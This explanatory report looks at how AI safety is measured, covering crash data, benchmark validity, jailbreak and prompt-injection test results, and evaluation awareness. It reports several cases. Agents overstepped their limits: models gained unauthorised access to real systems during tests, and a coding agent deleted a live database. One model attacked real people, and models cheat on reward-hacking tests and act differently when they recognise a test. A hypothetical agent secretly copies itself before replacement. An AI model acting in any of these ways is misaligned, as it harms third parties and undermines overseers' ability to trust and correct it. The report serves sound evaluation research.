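The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports under an order that covers automated cars and some driver-assistance systems. Crashes are closer than disengagements to what the public cares about, but the reports have other gaps. Some are incomplete or unverified at first, several may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. Most importantly, the database does not include miles driven, so an operator that doubles its fleet will probably report about twice as many crashes even if its cars are as safe as before.

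The choice of unit can also distort a comparison. Waymo gives the example of US crashes in 2022, when police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the first figure would make a fleet that crashes as often as the average human driver look more than 70% worse.

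### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports to NHTSA, combines them with its mileage, and compares the result with police records of human drivers in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
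|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. A 95% interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, but even the top of that range is 85% below the human figure. Waymo's cars have therefore driven more than enough miles to show that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on these streets.

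Waymo's 271.3 million miles are not ample evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of their 95% confidence standard, and the right local rate for city streets may well be lower, which would raise the number of miles needed. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison and does not report deaths as a separate category.

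NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted records would give a reduction of about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data, and under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, its advantage there is larger than the table shows.

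Waymo also weights the human crash rates by where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes. It can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The comparison leaves out motorways and contains almost no snow. Analysts also caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. That makes it the right comparison for predicting what happens if Waymo replaces average drivers, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

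The totals combine every version of Waymo's software, so the problem of model updates arises here too. Waymo argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it relies on a separate safety case for each release. The argument against splitting the data is becoming weaker for serious injuries. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June, and human drivers would have had about 11 serious crashes over that distance. A single quarter could therefore reveal a large advantage over human drivers, but it would be too short to reveal a modest decline from one version to the next.

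### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues use these cases to explain how accurate records can lead to false claims about any deployed AI system. In a construct mismatch, the recorded event is not what the claim is about, as when disengagements are used to measure safety. In an exposure mismatch, nobody has counted the opportunities for failure. In a domain mismatch, the data come from conditions other than those the claim covers. In a capture mismatch, organisations notice, define or log events differently, so a more careful organisation can appear to have a worse record.

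Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to be true before operating data can support a claim. Evaluators start with the claim rather than the data they happen to have, then define the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use and how events are recorded. They also state who had access to the data, who chose the comparison and how independent they were. Independence is difficult because the operator usually has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Outsiders often can't do the analysis without the operator, so Lin and colleagues would let operators take part but ask for open methods, outside audits and replication. Waymo does fairly well by this standard because, although it conducts its own analysis, it publishes the mileage and crash lists that others need to repeat it.

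Lin and colleagues have proposed this contract but not tested it, and their detailed evidence comes entirely from driving. It could also apply to a coding agent. Suppose a company like Replit claimed that its agent destroys customers' data less often than a rival's. The outcome would be any loss of live data that the customer did not ask for, whether or not the data could be recovered. The exposure would be the number of sessions in which the agent had permission to change a live database, because counting other sessions would make the failure rate look lower. The two companies would need customers of similar skill. Both would have to detect losses from database logs rather than complaints, and an outsider would have to check those logs. Otherwise, one company might have fewer known accidents only because it has fewer customers.

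### Checking a hospital model against patients' records

The external check of a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, is an early example of what such work can find. Epic, a US company that sells medical records software, offered hospitals a model that continually scored each patient's risk. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but there was little independent evidence of how well it worked. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. This measures discrimination, meaning how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it, and guessing would score 0.5.

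*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared a sepsis model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model would have raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12% of the alarms were for patients who had or developed sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to check thousands of alarms to find them.

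Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals do before they start using the model. A different threshold would have changed the balance between false alarms and missed cases, but not the 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The study covered only one hospital system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of sepsis onset and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

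The researchers could count the missed cases only because the hospital recorded every stay, including those in which the model raised no alarm. Incident reports would probably not have exposed the problem, because nurses notice false alarms but have no event to report when a patient develops sepsis without an alarm.

### Failures that nobody noticed

How much a record without failures shows depends on how well people looked for them. Drug researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. When a report says a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

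A small change to the rule allows for poor detection. If people notice only a share d of all failures, then n uses without a noticed failure give an upper bound of:

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If users report every failure, 30,000 uses without a report show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If they report only one failure in 20, the same 30,000 uses show only that the rate is below 1 in 500. Companies seldom know what share of failures users report, and it is probably lowest for failures that look like success, such as a plausible wrong answer. Voluntary reports are therefore a poor basis for calculating rates. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies not to use such reports to classify how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, companies instead apply the rule of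 three to the earlier trials, even though this can make the side effect seem more common than it is.

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how much an incident count can depend on the search. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, because a test environment that should have been sealed off was connected to the internet. Anthropic, the partner that built the environment and the two affected organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had all been unaware of this. The earliest incident dated from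 April, so for about three months no cases were known.

The first review was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts quickly had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. In August, staff gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation came across this set and found a fourth incident in it, which had happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

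The wider search is reassuring, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The four incidents involved seven runs, and dividing those by 481 million transcripts gives about one in 69 million. That figure is meaningless because most of the transcripts gave the model no reason or opportunity to attack anyone. Six of the first 141,006 runs gives one in 23,500, but even that is doubtful because Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have had internet access. A useful rate would count only runs in which a model had instructions to attack a target, a working connection to the outside world and none of the usual safeguards. Anthropic has not published that number. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but these counts aren't enough to confirm or refute that.

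The search may also have missed cases. It found all four known incidents, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Using Claude as the reviewer adds the risk that the transcripts will mislead it. When Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the most worrying of the incidents because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Different monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught it reliably. The search also covered only Anthropic's own transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported a case from its own work in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

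Developers could measure how well their searches detect failures by planting known failures in their logs and counting how many the search finds. If they planted 60 varied examples and the search found them all, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of failures like those.

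## Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Developers can search logs for failures only after people have used a model. When they release a new model, they often cite safety benchmarks, which score how it responds to harmful requests, misleading questions or chances to cheat. Each benchmark usually measures one part of safety under one set of conditions, and some popular ones have mostly measured capability. A good score supports some claims about a model's safety better than others.

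### What a safety claim can assert

| The claim | Evidence it needs | What can make it expire |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Hard tests of that ability, with strong elicitation and no safeguards | A new model, a better scaffold or a larger budget |
| The model lacks a harmful propensity | Its behaviour in many realistic situations, including some where misbehaving would pay | Further training, new tools or an unfamiliar setting |
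| Safeguards stop misuse | Persistent attacks by skilled people on the product that customers get | A new method of attack or a change of settings |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of likelihood and severity, and a stated limit | Any of the changes above, more users or better-equipped attackers |

A claim that AI models can't do something can become false when the next model is released. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which an attacker has to obtain the administrator's encrypted password. Earlier OpenAI models had never succeeded, and the institute expected the test to last at least a few months. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15 hours and about $168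 on average. The institute tested it without its cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show what the public version would do.

To check a claim about a model's propensity to misbehave, testers have to give it chances to do so, and it may behave better than usual if it recognises the test.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It defines these as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it puts the cost for those models above $14,200. The attacks combined publicly known techniques, and FAR.AI calls its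 standard a floor because a new technique could still break a model that meets it.

A developer who claims that the remaining risk is acceptable has to combine all this evidence with a judgement about the outside world. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on capabilities, safeguards and threat modelling (working out who might cause harm and how). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) makes similar divisions. A claim about acceptable risk can change even if the model stays the same. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for rating ways round a model's cyber safeguards. The most important factor is how much an attacker gains beyond what other available tools offer. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak can get a lower rating.

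A benchmark designed to test one safety claim can be useless for testing another. Scale AI's *Fortress* tests whether models comply with malicious requests, whereas WMDP tests whether they have knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A model with good safeguards could score well on Fortress while having all the knowledge that WMDP tests for.

### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything that capability benchmarks did not. If they didn't, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. Several of them are at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit.

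They first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, PC₁. Model i's score on this combination is its capabilities score:

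capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. Scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where higher scores meant safer models, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

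| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising models that surpass their supervisors | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
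| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding US stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

The negative figures mean that more capable models behaved worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly track capability while tests of propensity may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. For example, the Brier score, a measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general-knowledge test, while another calibration measure, based only on the gap between confidence and success, had a 20.1% correlation.

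Ren and colleagues also criticize Google DeepMind for misusing BBQ, a test of social bias, by presenting higher scores on some of its questions as a safety result. These questions contain enough information to settle the answer, and BBQ's designers included them for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

### What the correlations can and can't show

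A high correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability is a good reason to doubt that a rising score reflects work specifically on safety, but it doesn't show that the benchmark is irrelevant to safety. A model that gives fewer false medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer for the patient who asks. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They want to identify research that improves safety by more than ordinary progress would. That matters to someone funding the research, while a hospital choosing a model cares about how many dangerous answers it gives, whatever the reason.

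The correlation also does not show that capability caused the higher safety scores. Developers with large budgets can train bigger models and pay for more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together. Ren and colleagues found similar correlations with the computing power used in training, but developers' budgets could explain those too.

The correlations are also imprecise. If the 26 models are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 61% to 91% for TruthfulQA and −7% to 64% for Discrim-Eval, so Discrim-Eval's correlation could be well above the 40% line. Even a correlation of 81% leaves about a third of the variation in the rankings unexplained (1 − 0.81² ≈ 0.34). The sample also included some very weak models, and a benchmark that separates weak from strong models by capability may still reveal real differences in safety among the strong ones.

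Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual percentages may no longer hold. Newer tests of safeguards don't include such correlations, but they suggest that resistance to attack doesn't simply increase with capability. The four models FAR.AI tested were all leading products at the time, yet the cost of breaking their safeguards differed by a factor of more than 100.

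### Known risks and pass rates

A benchmark can measure something other than capability and still miss much of what makes a system dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) covered only risks that their designers had defined in advance, often with a fixed list of prompts. Another 33 tested for new forms of known risks, and two tested for unforeseen risks. The remaining five covered problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers tend to neglect, such as errors on unfamiliar data. Only 72 of the 210 specified which risks they left out.

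In 166 benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those justified their scale. Under a plain failure rate, a rude remark can count as much as usable instructions for a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale is meant to grade severity and likelihood separately, but it covers only jailbreaks used in cyberattacks.

Yu and colleagues also suggest adjusting failure rates for how often users make each kind of request:

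estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% involved hateful content. Multiplying these shares by the proportion of benchmark requests the model didn't refuse gives an estimated one unrefused request about self-harm per 91,000 requests and one involving hateful content per 15,000. The second rate is about six times the first, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

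This adjustment helps, but it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's. It also ignores how much harm each answer does. One bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than six hateful jokes, so an estimate that included severity might reverse the order.

### Answers to questions and actions by agents

A safety benchmark is weakest as evidence of behaviour when it consists of questions about what a model would do and a company then uses the model as an agent. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests in which a model reads a short description of a situation and answers which action is right or which it would choose. In one such test, the model takes the role of a babysitter and must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to a potentially lethal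 substance.

These tests assume that a model's answers match its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that this behaviour carries over to situations outside the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the first assumption. They imagine a model at an AI company that could secretly copy itself before it is replaced. A questionnaire would describe this situation in a few sentences and ask the model whether it would make the copy. An agent at work would receive a fire-safety policy, a list of files, a cheerful email about an upgrade and a stream of chat about lunch. It would have to work out that it had a choice to make, and it could then act through many small steps instead of picking an option from a list.

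The Replit deletion suggests that such answers can be a poor guide to what a model will do. The models behind the agent would almost certainly have answered no if asked whether to delete a live database during a code freeze. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that the general question is still open. They show that testers have not justified inferring a model's actions from its answers, but not that the inference usually fails. Researchers could test it by comparing a model's answers with its actions in the same situations.

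Their criticism also covers MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which a model chooses among written options in a story. Its scores did not rise with capability in the safetywashing study, but they may still be a poor guide to how an agent behaves.

### What benchmark developers think

Some people who build safety benchmarks have similar doubts. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). The interviewees hoped that benchmarks would guide progress, allow comparisons and hold developers to account, but often didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One thought safety benchmarks were often part of a company's public relations, with no clear consequence for a bad score. Another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

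The interviewees in industry based their own decisions on other evidence. They used red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), user logs and feedback. These sources are closer to real use than a published list of prompts, but outsiders rarely see the results.

The interviewees also had trouble defining harm. One who worked on mental health needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking to get experts to agree on which answers were harmful. Some others saw disagreement as a real feature of the subject, because people have different ideas of what is safe. A benchmark with one correct answer per question hides those differences. Five interviewees recruited through social media and the researchers' own contacts can't represent the whole field. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxic language and well-being, so their experience may not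 apply to tests for weapons or cyberattacks, where experts may agree more easily on what counts as harm.

### Different scores for the same model

Safety covers many properties, and a model can do well on some and badly on others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company, launched in late 2026 and publishes results from 17 benchmarks, with reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private.

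GPT-6.2 Astra has some of the best results. Attacks seeking its help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time, and those involving biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time. In 0.8% of runs on a reward hacking test, it exploited a loophole instead of doing the task properly. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did worse on all three, with 5.7%, 6.2% and 8.0%.

Google's models did better on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best scores, ahead of every OpenAI and Anthropic model. But another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of runs in the reward-hacking test. These are different models, so the contrast mainly shows that a developer's name is a poor guide to a model's safety.

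Cisco, another security vendor, found a clearer contrast within single models when it compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but had the best result of all 15 models in conversations, where about 8% of attacks succeeded. Most of the other models did worse in conversations than against single messages. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates against GPT-5.4 of 2.7% for single-message attacks and 24.7% for conversations, and against Gemini 3 Pro of 18.1% and 73.3%. Settings also affected the results, with attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeding in 43.5% of conversations when its reasoning mode was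 on and 88.3% when it was off.

OpenAI found similarly mixed results in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in an exchange where it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the Claude models were especially good at following complex instructions but more prone to certain jailbreaks than OpenAI's models. They avoided false statements partly by refusing to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests, which made them much less useful.

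The number of attempts also affects these scores. For weapons-related attacks, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.986^100) of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra, and over a 99% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks never work and skilled attackers learn from their failures, but a low success rate per attempt may still give little protection against a persistent attacker. For prompt injection, Gray Swan instead reports the chance of success within 15 attacks. This was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, or about 17% per attack if attacks were independent.

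Two tests of the same property can disagree. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a rival test from the Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench and 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker. Both figures could be right, because the rate depends on how tempting the tasks are and what counts as cheating. A buyer can't treat either figure as the share of ordinary jobs in which the model would cheat.

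Gray Swan sells services to developers that it also ranks. Its home page lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic among the organisations that trust it, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises testing before release, including for prompt injection. According to its *Latest News*, the company has raised $40 million from investors and also sells software that protects agents from such attacks. Demand for that software may rise if models look vulnerable. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. It also works closely with developers on research. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who studied prompt injection through a public competition, include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as British and US government testers. These ties give Gray Swan unusual expertise and access,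 but the questions are private, so outsiders can't easily check whether customers get any advantage.

### What safety benchmarks catch

A benchmark can reveal a fault that ordinary users would never notice. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block them. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused under the same conditions.

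After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the fault. A weakness in the classifiers could then have exposed users to a model with little resistance of its own. The perfect score after the repair is somewhat weaker evidence, because OpenAI knew by then which behaviour SecureBio was testing.

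This case is also a good reason to use benchmarks that test known risks with fixed prompts. They are poor at finding unforeseen dangers, but repeating the same test on each version of a model shows whether a known protection has disappeared. If the attacks changed every time, it would be harder to tell whether a different result came from the model or the test.

Failures on a safety benchmark are usually more informative than passes, since a refusal shows only that one attack did not work. Andy Zou of Gray Swan argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security because real attackers adapt. Zou cites a public contest in which people got agents to violate policies 60,000 times, about once every 25 chats.

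Some benchmarks also detect models that look safe because they refuse too much. Fortress pairs each malicious request with a harmless one on a similar subject and reports how much harmful content a model produces and how often it refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first measure and the worst possible on the second.

A test has to be large enough to detect regressions. Cisco recommends that developers hold back a model for review if it gets more than three percentage points worse on the attacks that succeed most often. Its own study used 1,456 conversations for 15 models, or about 97 per model. At an attack success rate of 25%, 97 conversations give a margin of error of about nine points either way. A developer that used so few would often miss a three-point decline or hold back a model that had not become worse.

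## Does a model's behaviour in tests predict its behaviour outside them?

A safety benchmark of any size records only what a model does while it is being tested. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of its propensity to misbehave when it gets the chance. The limitation matters little in a capability test, because a model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it noticed the test. It matters much more in a propensity test. Suppose a coding agent leaves a live database alone, as instructed, throughout such a test. It may do so because it generally follows instructions or because it has recognised the test. It gets the same score either way, but a customer's database is safe only if the agent also follows instructions in ordinary work.

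Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It can bias results in either direction, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench*. A model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it assumes a simulation has no consequences. In tests of skill, it may deliberately underperform or use its awareness of the test to cheat.

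### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. Twelve models read records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about where each came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. The real records came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

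*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own traffic to compare how GPT-5.2 classifies tests and real conversations. It reports that the model classified at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of test as tests, but classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The model's reasoning mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

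Models are much less consistent about raising the possibility that they are being tested when nobody asks. AISI discusses recent models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), covers a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic looked for signs that the model was aware of being evaluated in its internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model linked such signs to a choice that Mythos 5.2 made, according to the system card, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%.

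| Model | What counted as awareness | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Recognising a test when asked | 98.9–100% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasoning, unprompted, that it was in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% of runs in alignment tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, before release | Considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness that a judge linked to a choice | 43% |

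These rates can't be ranked against each other because their definitions and scenarios differ so much. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how models respond to hints about a user's preferences. In that study, 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time in every condition.

The 96% also shows less than it may seem to, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. If a model had the same thought in 96% of ordinary jobs, the thought would not help it tell tests from real work, so a rate in tests is more informative alongside the rate in real use. OpenAI has both rates for GPT-5.2. The model reasoned that it was in an alignment test in only 0.018% of real conversations, and this reasoning was at least 67 times as common in alignment tests.

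### Does recognition change what a model does?

A model that refuses a harmful request after noticing that the request looks like a test might have refused anyway. To show that this awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to compare what the model does with and without the awareness. Sorting transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test can mislead, because a strange scenario may make the model both more likely to mention a test and more cautious.

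Some researchers therefore edit the model's written reasoning, adding or removing the thought that it is in a test, and let the model continue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews this work and finds mixed results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on how open models behaved. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refuse more requests on the Fortress benchmark. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions in models trained not to act covertly. Some of the apparent benefit of that training may therefore have come from the models recognising tests more often.

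The disagreement may come partly from differences in what kind of test a model thinks it is in. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that, on the Fortress benchmark, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought it was being tested on following instructions than when it thought its limits were being tested. An experiment that averages over both beliefs could find almost no effect even if each belief changed the model's behaviour considerably.

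Other researchers change a model's internal activity instead of its words. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a speaker describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic weakened features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that the original test had made the model look better than it was. But the intervention might have made the model less wary in general, which could increase misbehaviour by itself.

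A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

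For Mythos 5.2, the 43% figure comes closest to measuring changed behaviour, because the judge model had to link awareness to a particular choice. However, cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction. A reader who wants to adjust the model's alignment results for awareness therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower them.

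Some testers have concluded that they can't make the adjustment. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and decided that its test results were of limited use because of the model's high awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for the same reason.

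### When a model misbehaves in a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a better reason to discount its good behaviour than its bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

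It is risky to excuse an attack in a simulation on the grounds that the model thought nobody was real. The July incident shows that a model can believe the same about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The mismatch between answers and actions also confirms that, at least in this scenario, asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work.

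Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests, but that the two organisations disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

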